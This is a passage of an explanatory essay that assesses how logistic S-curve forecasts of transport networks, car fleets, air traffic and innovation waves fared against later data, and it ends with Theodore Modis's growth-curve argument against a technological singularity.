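| World air traffic | Estimated | Growth would end early in the 21st century |
| Share of a list of innovations already in use | Length of the list | A new wave between 1984 and 2000 |

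### Canals, railroads and roads

Nakicenovic (1987) gives the clearest sequence in *Transportation and Energy Systems in the U.S.*, where he fitted a logistic curve to the length of each American transport network. The growth time in the table is the time a network takes to grow from 10% to 90% of its final length. The last two dates are calculated from the midpoint and the growth time.

| Network | Ceiling (miles) | Midpoint | Growth time | 90% | 99% |
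|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canals | 4,000 | 1835 | 30 years | 1850 | 1866 |
| Main railroad track | 300,000 | 1890 | 47 years | 1914 | 1939 |
| Surfaced roads | 3.5 million | 1946 | 55 years | 1974 | 2003 |

The canal network was 3,600 miles long in 1850, 90% of the ceiling of its logistic curve, and levelled off about twenty years later. The rail network stopped growing in 1929, ten years before its curve reaches 99% of its ceiling, and had lost a third of its track by the 1980s.

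Only the road curve included a forecast, and the network was already 97% complete when it was made. The forecast held, since surfaced roads cannot have gone far past the curve's ceiling. The United States had 3.85 million miles of road of all kinds in 1981 and has about 4.2 million now, some of it still dirt.

The midpoints are about 55 years apart. In *On a Fifty Years Pulsation in Human Affairs*, Marchetti (1983) added federal airways, with a midpoint in 1995, though he acknowledged that his data for canals and airways were very incomplete. He guessed that magnetically levitated trains would come next, perhaps in vacuum tunnels, with the first lines starting around 2000, and he told readers to watch the Japanese.

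The date was about right, since a 30-kilometer maglev line to Shanghai's airport opened to passengers in the early 2000s. But no country has built a network of such lines, and Japan's line from Tokyo to Nagoya will not open before the mid-2030s. Marchetti had described ordinary railways as in decay, yet China has since built roughly 50,000 kilometers of high-speed line on steel rails.

In the same paper, Marchetti sorted the opening dates of the world's subway systems into three groups, about 54 years apart. The earliest group contained only London and New York. The latest was about half complete, and he estimated its final size from the openings so far. He called such estimates "a tricky job" and invited people to check in a few years. On his curve, most of the remaining systems would have opened by about 1990, but dozens of Chinese cities have opened their first subway line since 2000.

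Marchetti's forecast for Italian gas pipelines was much better. In 1984 he tried one ceiling after another until the log-odds plot looked straight. He settled on about 30,000 kilometers of trunk line, twice the length at the time, and guessed that such estimates were accurate to within 10%. Italy's main gas network is now about 33,000 kilometers long. Definitions of a trunk line vary, but this is a real success for a ceiling estimated from only the first half of the curve.

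### Car fleets

Marchetti (1983), in *The Automobile in a System Context*, fitted logistic curves to the number of registered cars in nine countries. He again found the ceilings by hand and called the fits perfect, though he admitted that the method was "slightly fishy". Until a fleet is halfway to its ceiling, curves with different ceilings look much the same.

A few years later, Grübler's *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures* (1990) fitted similar curves to data for 1950 to 1987 and gave each ceiling a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The table compares both sets of ceilings with rounded recent figures from national registers, in millions of cars.

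| Country | Marchetti's ceiling | Grübler's ceiling (90% range) | Cars in 1986–87 | Cars now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 17 | 18.1 (16.4–19.9) | 17.0 | 34 |
| France | 20 | 23.8 (21.4–26.1) | 22.0 | 39 |
| Italy | 20 | 24.6 (22.1–27.0) | 23.3 | 41 |
| Japan | 21 | 30.1 (27.1–33.1) | 29.5 | 62 |
| Sweden | 4 | 3.4 (3.1–3.7) | 3.4 | 5 |
| Austria | 3.2 | 2.9 (2.6–3.1) | 2.7 | 5 |

Every fleet in the table is now well above both ceilings and above the top of Grübler's range. France, Italy and Japan passed Marchetti's ceilings within about four years of publication. Since Grübler's ceilings were only slightly higher than the fleets of 1986–87, a forecast of no growth would have been almost as accurate.

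Grübler's curves explained more than 99% of the variation in every rich country he fitted, but his ranges assumed that the logistic curve was the right one. He tried other growth curves and rejected them, partly because their ceilings were unrealistic and differed widely from each other. That disagreement suggested that the data did not determine the ceiling.

Grübler estimated a worldwide ceiling of 464 million cars, with a range of 404 to 524 million. There are now more than 1.2 billion. He had checked his estimate by adding up separate forecasts for twenty countries, which held over 90% of the world's cars, and the two methods agreed. This check could reveal arithmetic errors but not the mistake all the curves shared.

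The largest error was about car ownership in poor countries. Ed Schmidt, a correspondent of Marchetti's, had noticed that countries that adopted the car late built up their fleets faster. Grübler found that ownership in these countries also seemed to level off lower, and included this in what he called Schmidt's Law. He concluded from this that India and China would probably end up with fewer than 10 cars per 1,000 people. China now has more than 200. In 1994 its government declared car manufacturing a pillar of the economy and began to encourage private ownership, a change that no one could have predicted from curves fitted to other countries' fleets.

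In 1986, South Korea had 16 cars per 1,000 people, and ownership was at too early a stage of growth for Grübler to fit a ceiling. He found that tripling fleets like South Korea's would barely change the world average. The country's car ownership has since risen about 25-fold.

Marchetti did not fully trust Schmidt's pattern. Extended to 2000, it implied that a country could fill its roads with cars in about four years, which he thought improbable.

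### Moving ceilings

The accuracy of the American forecasts depends on which vehicles are counted. Marchetti forecast a ceiling of 200 million cars, and Grübler forecast 158 million. Americans now own about 100 million "automobiles" by the official count, which leaves out pickups and sport utility vehicles, and about 260 million with those included. Nakicenovic counted every road vehicle since 1850, including horse-drawn ones, and estimated a ceiling of about 350 million after 2030. There are now about 285 million motor vehicles, so his forecast may still come true.

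Marchetti tested his method on older American data and found that someone using it in 1935 would have put the ceiling at 25 million cars. He suggested that the car system had "perceived" a different limit in those years. Nakicenovic gave a more concrete explanation. Cars were replacing horses until about 1930, when hardly any road horses were left. Growth paused, then resumed as people began to drive where they had once taken the train. This explains the pause, but a forecaster in 1935 would have needed to know that there would be a second, larger market for cars.

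Marchetti's forecast for West Germany had a similar problem. The fleet had passed his ceiling of 19 million cars before he published. He refitted the last six years separately, got a ceiling of 23 million, and suggested that the fleet might swing above and below its limit, as American coal output had done. By 1986–87 West Germans owned 28 million cars. If a new ceiling can be fitted whenever a fleet passes the old one, no fleet size would disprove the method.

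Marchetti extended the idea of natural limits to road deaths. The US death rate had stayed near 25 a year per 100,000 people for decades, and he found similar rates in six other countries. He concluded that society tolerates a fixed level of road deaths, so seat belts might save fewer lives than expected because drivers would take more risks. The US rate is now about 12, and the rate in most of western Europe is below 6.

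### Air travel

Nakicenovic fitted a curve to world air passenger traffic and expected traffic to level off after 2000, about 40% above its mid-1980s level. Grübler quotes a later version of this forecast with a ceiling of 200 million passenger-kilometers per hour, or 1.75 trillion a year. Airlines flew about 9 trillion passenger-kilometers in 2024, roughly five times that ceiling.

Grübler's own forecast included freight and mail. He converted passengers into weight at 90 kilograms each, including luggage, and estimated a ceiling of 289 billion tonne-kilometers a year, with a 90% range of 243 to 335 billion. He expected traffic to reach this ceiling after 2010, but it had done so by the mid-1990s. By the same conversion, passengers alone now account for about 810 billion tonne-kilometers a year.

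He did allow for a new period of growth after 2000, but only after a slowdown, which never came. Total traffic, including freight, has grown fivefold since the late 1980s, or by about 4.4% a year. That is slower than in the decades before, so the curves reflected a real fall in the percentage growth rate, but they put the end of growth too early.

Nakicenovic did better with the aircraft themselves. He measured each model by its passenger capacity multiplied by its speed. The DC-3 of 1935 reached about 7,400 passenger-kilometers per hour and the Boeing 747 of 1969 about 500,000. The successful long-distance airliners lay on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1.2 million, and most of the unsuccessful ones lay below the curve. The Concorde had 100 seats and would have needed about 250 to reach the curve.

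Since the 747 was near the middle of the curve, Nakicenovic reasoned that a stretched version could meet demand for the next two decades and that a new aircraft with 700 to 800 seats would be very risky. The first larger airliner, the Airbus A380, entered service in 2007, twenty years after the forecast. Airbus stopped making it in 2021 because it had sold too few.

But Grübler also concluded from the same curve that a nearly constant number of long-range aircraft could carry all the additional passengers, because aircraft capacity and traffic were growing at the same rate. Airlines instead bought many more planes of moderate size, and the world's commercial fleet of all types has grown from about 8,000 to more than 25,000.

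### Waves of innovation

In his 1980 paper, Marchetti also applied the method to inventions. The German economist Gerhard Mensch had compiled lists of "basic innovations", products or processes that start a new industry, such as the telephone or nylon. Mensch found that they came in clusters. Marchetti divided the innovations into three waves and plotted the fraction of each wave already in use.

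The waves were centered on 1828, 1880 and 1937, so the next center should come about 55 years later, in 1992. The time each wave took to go from 10% to 90% fell from 47 years to 33 and then to 23. Dividing by roughly the square root of 2 again gives 16 years, so the new wave should reach 10% in 1984 and 90% in 2000. Marchetti guessed that it would create about a hundred new industries.

The World Wide Web, digital mobile phones and lithium-ion batteries all came into use in those years. But the microprocessor came earlier and the smartphone later, and nobody had fixed in advance what would count as a basic innovation. So the forecast of a wave is hard to score, though some of the predictions attached to it are easier:

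| Prediction in 1980 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The real price of oil falls sharply within a few years | Correct: the fall came in 1986 |
| The recession ends in 1984 | Roughly correct: the American economy grew by about 7% that year |
| Nuclear power saturates the electricity systems of several countries in the early 1990s | Correct for France, at about three-quarters of its electricity |
| Reactors then start to make fuels, and hydrogen-powered airliners are in sight | Wrong |
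| A new primary energy source, probably fusion, is due around 2025 | Right date, wrong source |

Marchetti expected fusion to supply about 1% of the world's energy in 2025, but it supplies none. Solar power passed 1% around 2018 or 2023, depending on how one counts electricity. Both years are close to his date, although he had expected almost nothing from solar power.

The nuclear prediction was also less successful outside France. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% now. Most countries stopped ordering reactors long before their grids ran out of room for more.

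In May 1984, with the recovery well under way, Marchetti wrote that the recession would continue for another ten years, although the 1980 paper he cited had forecast that it would end in 1984.

The good fits are weak evidence for the waves. If fifty innovations were spread evenly over fifty years, with no cluster, their running total would still stay within about 5 percentage points of a logistic curve between 10% and 90%. Marchetti advised readers to ignore the ends of his curves, where the difference between an even spread and a logistic curve would show most clearly.

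The division into waves was also flexible. Marchetti's list for the earliest wave includes the deep-sea cable, introduced in 1866, but the plaster cast, introduced in 1852, is on the list for the next wave. Moving late innovations into the earlier wave makes each list look more like a complete S-curve.

### How to find a long wave

Marchetti connected the innovations he studied to long economic waves. The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff had described these in the 1920s as waves in prices and economic activity, each lasting about fifty years. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter later explained the waves by clusters of innovations, which create industries that grow together and then stagnate together.

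Such waves are not visible in most raw data because growth hides them. Nakicenovic (1985), in *Patterns of Change*, explains how to bring them out, using American prices and energy use since 1800:

1. Estimate the long-term trend, for instance by taking a 50-year moving average.
2. Calculate by what percentage each year's value lies above or below the trend.
3. Smooth these percentages with a 15-year moving average to remove ordinary business cycles.

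This procedure favors waves about half a century long. If P is the length of a regular fluctuation in years, and both averages are centered on the year in question, the fraction of the fluctuation that survives is

(1 − sin(50π/P)/(50π/P)) × sin(15π/P)/(15π/P)

| Length of the fluctuation | Fraction that survives |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 26% |
| 30 years | 74% |
| 40 years | 93% |
| 50 years | 86% |
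| 100 years | 35% |
| 200 years | 10% |

This treatment leaves fluctuations of forty or fifty years almost unchanged and largely removes much shorter and much longer ones. Prices that wandered at random would therefore also seem to move in long waves after it was applied.

Nakicenovic anticipated part of this objection. For energy use, he repeated the calculation with an exponential and a logistic trend in place of the moving average. All three versions rose and fell together, and he concluded that the broad pattern did not depend on the method. This is a fair reply to the charge that the 50-year average created the waves. But one low point came in 1897 with the moving average and in 1883 with the other trends, a difference of more than a quarter of a cycle. He accepted that the moving average was poorly suited to dating the turning points, yet used it for his other examples because it was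 the easiest to compute.

Nearly two centuries of data cover only three or four waves. Adding more series does not help much, since prices, steel and energy use all respond to the same wars and depressions. The waves also differ between series. Steel production turned one or two decades before prices, which Nakicenovic thought might make it an early warning, and merchant shipping had an extra peak around 1950.

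Marchetti allowed even more freedom in timing when he compared the American energy wave with murders and suicides. He found that they matched very well, "with phases advanced or retarded". Murders peaked in the middle of the downswing. The ratio of women to men among suicides followed a cycle of only 25 years, which he matched to both the peaks and the troughs of the wave. In a 54-year cycle, a date chosen at random has an even chance of falling within 13.5 years of a peak. If matches with troughs also count, every date falls within that range.

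Later oil prices are a fairer test because Marchetti did not have them. He wrote that energy prices had spiked at the midpoint of every cycle, most recently around 1980, and he put the next midpoint around 2040. In 2011 and 2012, roughly halfway between those midpoints, oil was about as expensive as in 1980, after adjusting for inflation.

Some defenders of long waves rely less on dates. According to a chapter on OpenMind, a site run by the Spanish bank BBVA, economists study short business cycles but avoid long ones, and one can understand modern economies only by studying how technology, institutions and cultural values change together over long periods. This approach may well be good history, and it does not need a fixed 54-year cycle, but without one it cannot supply the dates that made Marchetti's forecasts possible. Nakicenovic wrote that it was inconclusive whether his American results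 applied more generally.

### From forecasts to scenarios

In his book, Grübler still forecast ceilings but did not try to develop a new theory of how infrastructure grows. He wrote that diffusion research, the study of how innovations spread, had many useful models but no framework to unite them. In the early 1990s, IIASA used the history of canals, railroads and cars to sketch a scenario for energy use and carbon emissions from passenger travel. In that scenario, car and air travel in rich countries again approached saturation within two or three decades.

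Nakicenovic went further in this direction when he led the work on the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000. The forty scenarios used different assumptions about population, wealth and technology, and the team did not assign them probabilities. This was closer to Häfele's approach than to Marchetti's. A set of scenarios is much harder to refute than a single dated forecast, but it gives a planner less information about what to expect.

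Marchetti kept making long projections. In *Toward Green Mobility*, Ausubel, Marchetti and Meyer looked 50 to 100 years ahead, using general principles drawn from past behavior. They described a transport system without emissions in which people travel hundreds of kilometers a day, and they expected new kinds of transport to spread slowly.

Grübler and Nakicenovic also studied what determines the speed of change. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) found that one vehicle technology replaces another considerably faster than whole transport systems change. Cars took 80% of the road market from horses in about 12 years in the United States and 20 in Britain, and American railroads switched from steam to diesel in little more than two decades. The railroad and road networks each took about fifty years to grow from 10% to 90% of their final length. A new locomotive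 can run on existing track, but the first trains needed new track wherever they ran.

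## Why logistic fits to early data misjudge the ceiling

While fitting logistic curves to car fleets, Marchetti noticed that curves with different ceilings look much the same until growth is about halfway to its limit. The table illustrates this with two logistic curves that both start at 1 with a k of 0.3 a year, but level off at 100 and 1,000. The last column has no ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Exponential |
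|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 48 | 83 | 90 |
| 20 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 30 | 99 | 890 | 8,103 |

The two logistic curves differ by 3% in year 5 and 17% in year 10. By year 20, one is more than three times as high as the other.

Even the 17% is more than a forecaster could see, because it assumes that k and the starting level are already known. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate both from the same data as the ceiling. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000, a k of 0.284 and a start of 1.025 stays within 3% of the lower curve throughout the first ten years. In year 20 it reaches 232, while the lower curve is at 80.

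### Noise and the inflection point

The only sign of a ceiling in early data is a fall in the percentage growth rate. For the curve with a ceiling of 100, the rate falls from 29.7% to 24.9% in ten years. If each yearly figure has a random error of 10%, a growth rate calculated from two consecutive figures has an error of about 14 percentage points, nearly three times the size of that fall.

Fitting all the years together averages out some of this noise. The next table gives the approximate standard error of the fitted ceiling for yearly figures with 10% noise. An estimate misses the true ceiling by more than one standard error about one time in three.

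| Data up to | Fraction of the ceiling reached | Standard error of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 17% | 149% |
| Year 12 | 27% | 71% |
| Year 15 | 48% | 28% |
| Year 20 | 80% | 9% |

The inflection point comes just after year 15. A forecaster who waits until then, rather than forecasting at year 10, has about 50% more data and an error less than a fifth as large. With an error of 149%, the data are consistent with growth that has no ceiling.

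Cleaner data would help if the process really followed a logistic curve. But *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes S-curves whose early part contains no information about the ceiling. In its example, growth is perfectly exponential until the quantity reaches half its limit, then slows. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until the lower one starts to bend, so even unlimited, error-free data from before that point could not distinguish them.

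Early data can also mislead when early adopters differ from everyone else. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population where one-tenth of the people differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged widely. Fitting a logistic curve to the first 18 days gives a definite ceiling, but that ceiling comes from the assumed formula.

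### Market shares

Share forecasts avoid this problem because the ceiling is 100% by definition. In the example above, a forecaster who knew the ceiling was 100 could date the inflection point from the same ten years of noisy data with a standard error of about five months.

That precision depends on the slope staying constant. Suppose a new product has 5% of a market and its log-odds rise by 0.2 a year. At that rate it will reach half the market in about 15 years, but if the slope falls to 0.1 right away, it will take about 29. Knowing the ceiling doesn't help predict such a change. The IIASA group's forecast for natural gas failed in this way.

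A share can also level off well below 100%, as hybrid corn's did in the dry western plains, so the forecaster may still not know the ceiling. The same is true of epidemics, which cannot infect more people than there are but usually stop earlier.

### Why the estimates tend to be too low

Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasters who fit S-curves to early data tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They recommend treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow very sharply.

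Their examples include a paper from July 2020 that forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. Confirmed cases passed 14 million that month and were more than ten times as high by September 2021. M. King Hubbert's 1956 forecast that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000 also came from a bell-shaped curve, which is the yearly growth of an S-curve. Hubbert was about right on the date of a peak in American production, around 1970, although fracking later raised output above it.

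Even strong supporters of the method acknowledge that it tends to underestimate the ceiling. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimated that he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical data. He warned that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early and as low as possible. To compensate, he fitted each data set several times with different weights on the points and kept the highest ceiling, which usually came from a fit that gave recent years more weight. His forecast of American Nobel prizewinners was still 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied that he had "simply been unlucky" and that 18% was within the expected error.

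A forecast in the same article missed by far more. Modis thought Microsoft might have filled about half its market niche by 2007, and he preferred a fit to the company's cumulative revenue since its founding. If the niche was half full, Microsoft's future sales would add up to roughly as much as its past sales. The company sold that much in about the next seven years, and its yearly revenue, adjusted for inflation, is now more than three times its 2007 level. Modis had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became, in effect, a different species. Its move into cloud computing might qualify, but nobody could have used that exception to correct the forecast in advance.

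### The simulations of Debecker and Modis

Modis had a figure for the expected error because he and Alain Debecker had measured it in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They generated artificial data from known logistic curves, added random errors and fitted new curves. They repeated this about 35,000 times, varying the size of the errors and the part of the curve that the data covered, and tabulated how far the fitted ceilings, slopes and dates were from the true ones.

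Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. In 2007 Modis quoted the same 20% error with 95% confidence.

The errors in the ceiling and the slope are also linked. According to extracts from Modis's 1992 book in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), a slower fitted growth rate goes with a higher ceiling. In the example at the start of this section, lowering k from 0.3 to 0.284 likewise allowed a ceiling ten times as high.

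The rule of thumb doesn't account for the number of data points. In the example, the data up to year 15 cover about half of the curve but include only 16 points. The standard error of 28% implies that the ceiling could be off by about 45% at the same 90% confidence, more than twice the error given by the rule.

A larger problem is that you can't tell what fraction of a curve the data cover without knowing its ceiling. Modis applied the rule to the fitted curve, but if the fitted ceiling is too low, the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do. Grübler's fit in the 1980s implied that Japan's car fleet had completed 98% of its growth, when it was less than halfway to today's size. The simulations also drew every artificial history from a logistic curve, so their error sizes don't account for the chance that the real process isn't logistic.

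### A simulation of early forecasts

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) measured the bias at much earlier stages. The main simulation used a true ceiling of 10,000, a k of 0.3, and 50 data points with random errors of 0.1 in the log-odds, which is about 10% of the quantity while it is still small. Wagenvoort cut off the data at various stages between 1% and 95% of the ceiling and fitted 10,000 simulated histories at each stage.

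One of the two fitting methods finds the ceiling that brings the log-odds closest to a straight line, which is essentially what Marchetti did by hand for Italian gas pipelines. The other, nonlinear least squares, fits the curve directly to the amounts and is the usual choice in statistical software. The table shows the results of both methods when the data stop at 5% of the true ceiling.

| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of the estimates |
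|---|---|---|
| Straightest log-odds line | 40% of the true ceiling | 20% to 55% |
| Nonlinear least squares | 70% of the true ceiling | 20% to 2,000% |

The first method's forecasts are consistently too low. The second method's median forecast is closer to the truth, but the method is so erratic that any single forecast is almost uninformative. It is erratic partly because it assumes errors are the same size at every stage, whereas the errors in these data grow with the quantity.

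The first method also put the inflection point about seven years ahead when it was really ten. But its estimates of k were nearly right, so its forecasts followed the true curve for a while and then flattened too soon. The bias in the ceiling lasted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. Wagenvoort found similar biases with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises quickly and approaches its ceiling slowly.

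### Correcting the bias

Because the bias follows a regular pattern, Wagenvoort could estimate it and remove much of it:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data, and keep its estimates of k and of the noise, which are roughly right even at an early stage.
2. Generate artificial histories with the same k and noise but a known ceiling, and cut them off at various stages.
3. Fit each artificial history and calculate the average ratio of the fitted ceiling to the true one at each stage.
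4. Find the stage at which the fitted inflection point is as far ahead as it is in the real data. Divide the real data's fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage, then estimate k and the inflection point again.

For example, if a fit to the real data gives a ceiling of 400, and fits at the matching stage give 40% of the true ceiling on average, the corrected ceiling is 1,000.

In simulations with data up to 5% of the ceiling, the correction raised the median estimate from 40% of the true ceiling to about 100%. The middle half of the corrected estimates ranged from 60% to 125%. But the correction works only if the noise has the form that the simulation assumes, and it no longer removes all the bias when the noise doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

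Real data can be noisier than that. Wagenvoort applied the correction to solar power and electric cars. The estimated noise was 0.52 in the solar data and around 0.4 in the electric car data, which covered only 15 years. The solar projection was about 9,000 gigawatts of panels by 2030, nearly five times the 2024 figure. Wagenvoort presented both projections as demonstrations of the method, not definitive forecasts.

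### An asymmetric curve for 120 technologies

For the thesis's second study, Wagenvoort worked with François Lafond, Joel Dyer and J. Doyne Farmer. They collected 1,362 historical series and kept 120, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones. They found that a lopsided S-curve, the Bertalanffy–Richards curve, fitted better overall than the logistic. Its percentage growth rate is

k(1 − (Q/L)^β)

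When β is 1, this is the logistic curve. Wagenvoort and colleagues used a β of 2/3 for every technology because they saw only weak evidence that it varied. With that value, absolute growth peaks at 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%, and the approach to the ceiling takes longer than the rise.

This small difference in shape has a large effect on early forecasts. At 10% of its ceiling, a logistic curve still grows at 90% of its initial rate, but the asymmetric curve has slowed to 78%. A forecaster who assumed the curve was logistic would conclude from that slowdown that the technology had already reached 22% of its ceiling. Their estimate of the ceiling would be less than half the real one, even with perfect data.

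Wagenvoort and colleagues rescaled each series by its own fitted ceiling, growth rate and date, and found that a single curve explained 93% of the variation. This is good evidence that technologies' growth curves have similar shapes, but little evidence that the curve can forecast growth, because the rescaling uses three numbers for each technology that nobody knows until its growth is nearly over.

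They also found a reason earlier studies disagreed about the best curve. The average of many logistic curves with different speeds and dates looks like a Gompertz curve, so a forecaster who fits only the average can choose the wrong shape for the individual curves.

### The backtests

Wagenvoort and colleagues then made forecasts using only the data up to the point where a technology had reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its final level. They used Bayesian statistics to combine the data for each technology with prior expectations about its growth rate and noise, which they based on the range of values in the whole collection. This gave a probability for every possible future level, with the median as the central forecast.

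At the 5% stage there were enough data for 68 of the 120 technologies. The median forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual level, even many decades ahead. Forecasts made at later stages had much smaller errors.

| Curve | Central forecasts from the 5% stage | Probability ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Bertalanffy–Richards | Lower error than the logistic at every later stage | Mostly reliable, somewhat too narrow at the top |
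| Logistic | Slightly to moderately worse | Almost as reliable |
| Gompertz | Best for the near future, much too low further ahead | Far too narrow |

The last column concerns calibration, or how well stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 90% range for each of many technologies, about 90% of the actual values should fall inside. The ranges for the Bertalanffy–Richards curve were somewhat too narrow, so the team widened them by an amount estimated from the backtests. Leaving out any one technology hardly changed that amount. For artificial data generated from the model itself, the ranges needed almost no widening, which shows that real technologies deviate from the curve in ways the model does not capture.

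The logistic curve performed nearly as well here as the asymmetric one. This suggests that much of the improvement over the IIASA forecasts came from using other technologies' histories and from giving a range instead of the single line Marchetti usually drew.

### What the backtests leave out

Wagenvoort and colleagues kept only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. They needed completed curves to check the forecasts, but a forecaster at the 5% stage doesn't know whether the technology will get that far. The sample therefore leaves out technologies that collapsed early. It also leaves out those still growing strongly, such as solar power, for which early ceiling estimates are most likely to be too low.

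The 80% rule also depends on a fitted ceiling. In 1935, growth in American car ownership would have looked nearly complete, because the fleet was close to the 25 million ceiling given by Marchetti's method. A technology whose growth is only pausing today could be included in the collection as if it had finished growing.

The rule also affects the finding that newer technologies spread faster. A slow technology from the 1990s cannot have finished spreading yet, so the recent part of the collection contains mainly fast ones. Wagenvoort and colleagues acknowledged this possible bias and got similar results when they repeated the analysis on a less strictly filtered set of 154 technologies, but that set still omits failures that nobody recorded.

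The team also chose the value of β and the prior expectations after looking at the complete histories, so the backtests used some information from after the forecast dates. This probably makes the results look only a little better than they should, because the same choices apply to all technologies.

The thesis treats nuclear power separately, as an example of an "exogenous disruption", a shock from outside the normal process of diffusion. The team stress-tested the method on this and other deliberately difficult energy cases, including supply shocks and sudden regulatory slowdowns. The label is reasonable, but it applies only in hindsight. In 1975 a forecaster could see rapid growth and a long list of planned reactors, but could not tell from the output figures whether nuclear power would keep growing. The probability ranges allow for such a stop only to the extent that similar ones occurred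 among the 120 technologies.

### Comparisons with other rules

Forecasting researchers had doubts about growth curves long before these simulations. In *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development* (1984), Meade reviewed published applications and questioned the value of long-term forecasts made with the curves. For *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Towhidul Islam tested seventeen curves on the spread of telephones in fifteen countries.

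*Technological Forecasting* (1998) counted 29 models that other researchers had recommended and sorted them into three classes by when growth peaks. It then tested whether the fit and the stability of the estimates could identify the right model in data simulated from known models. They could usually narrow the choice to a class but not to the best model, so the paper recommended combining several forecasts. A close fit is weak evidence for a particular ceiling, since models that fit equally well can have very different ceilings.

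Forecasters can also leave out the ceiling. In 2013, Béla Nagy, Farmer and colleagues backtested six formulas for the falling costs of 62 technologies. Two of the simplest did best. In one, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and in the other, each year. This shows that a forecaster can predict costs well over a decade or two without estimating where progress will end. It doesn't show that exponential curves beat S-curves in general, because the study tested forecasts of cost rather than market size.

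The obvious simple forecasts of an amount are that it stays the same and that it keeps growing at its current rate. Both would do badly over the long run on Wagenvoort's 120 technologies. For a technology at 5% of its ceiling, a no-change forecast is eventually too low by a factor of twenty, while an exponential one overshoots without limit. But the collection contains only technologies that grew a lot and then slowed down, so an S-curve's main assumption is true in every case. For fuels in 2000, which nobody had selected this way, the no-change forecast beat the logistic one.

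### When S-curve forecasts have shown skill

S-curve forecasts have done best when growth was well under way and something other than the fitted curve limited its final level. Italy's gas pipelines met both conditions, since they had to serve a country whose size and main cities would not change. The diesel forecast succeeded at an even earlier stage of growth because the ceiling was the railroads' whole fleet.

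Logistic fits misjudged the ceiling for cars even though fleets appeared to have reached the halfway point. Their growth had slowed by the 1980s, but neither roads nor incomes fixed the final number of cars, and the fleets grew far past their fitted ceilings. Air traffic and American oil production also grew far past theirs.

Before the inflection point, the record supports forecasts of growth over the next few years and wide ranges for the long run, but not a single ceiling. Wagenvoort's forecasts for wind and solar power show how much narrower the long-run range is once growth visibly slows. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and the 90% range for its yearly output in 2050 is 4 to 17 trillion kilowatt-hours, roughly a fourfold spread. Solar power is still growing almost exponentially, and its range is 13 to 470 trillion, a 36-fold spread, with a median of about 80 trillion.

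## How the method became an argument against runaway technological progress

Theodore Modis, the physicist and consultant who refitted the world energy curves, took much of his approach from Marchetti. He used it to argue against a technological singularity, a point at which self-reinforcing progress becomes too fast to predict.

### What Modis took from Marchetti

Modis's 1992 book, extracted in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)*, retells a conversation in which Marchetti claimed that people everywhere are happiest when they travel for about 70 minutes a day and spend 15% of their income on it. Faster vehicles would therefore make people go further without saving them time. Modis adopted the idea behind this claim, that human societies keep certain quantities stable, as a body does its temperature. He also adopted the comparison with biology, in which a product multiplies in its market as rabbits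 multiply in a field, until the niche is full.

Modis was more careful than Marchetti about when to use the curve. When Modis suggested that anything that grows will fit a logistic, Marchetti replied, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis thought Marchetti was being provocative. His own conditions were that something must be able to multiply and must compete for a limited resource. But he also accepted a good fit to a large part of the curve as sufficient evidence for using it.

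Both men treated the curve as a natural law. In the 1992 book, Modis wrote that economists would change a model when the evidence went against it, but that deviations from natural growth must come from how the forecaster used the model. He later added that a forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that had already happened during the years covered by the data. For example, a company that has often faced strong new competitors cannot blame a missed forecast on another one.

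Modis was less strict about energy. In 2012 he showed that coal had kept market share that natural gas should have taken according to the old curves. He concluded that the gap put pressure on the energy system, and that this pressure would probably come through environmentalists. He took the failed forecast as a sign of tension in society rather than revising the curve.

### The argument against the singularity

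In 2005 the journal that had published Fisher and Pry's model asked Modis to review *The Singularity Is Near*, by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected a singularity around 2045, and one of his main graphs used data Modis had collected. Modis set out his full reply in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

Modis started from the premise that natural growth never stays exponential. Kurzweil had already accepted that his exponential trends would turn into S-curves, but only after the singularity, so Modis had to show that they would do so much sooner.

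Modis began by asking when a logistic curve becomes visibly different from the exponential it initially resembles. If f is the fraction of the ceiling that growth has reached, the exponential is 1 + f/(1 − f) times as high as the logistic curve. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 0.13/0.87, or 15%, which he thought most people would notice. The ceiling is then about seven times the current level.

This gives a minimum for the growth still to come. A trend that still looks exponential is probably below 13% of its ceiling, with at least a sevenfold increase ahead. To rule out a singularity, Modis also needed a maximum, which he drew from biology. Rabbits can easily eat a tree seedling that is less than a tenth of its final height, and he argued by analogy that a process at less than about 10% of its potential cannot have a serious impact on society. He then looked at three histories and judged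 that growth began to matter greatly at 7% of the ceiling for American oil, 8% for world population and about 12.5% for the number of transistors on a chip. He concluded that growth from that point on could be at most 14-fold, which he considered too little to be alarming.

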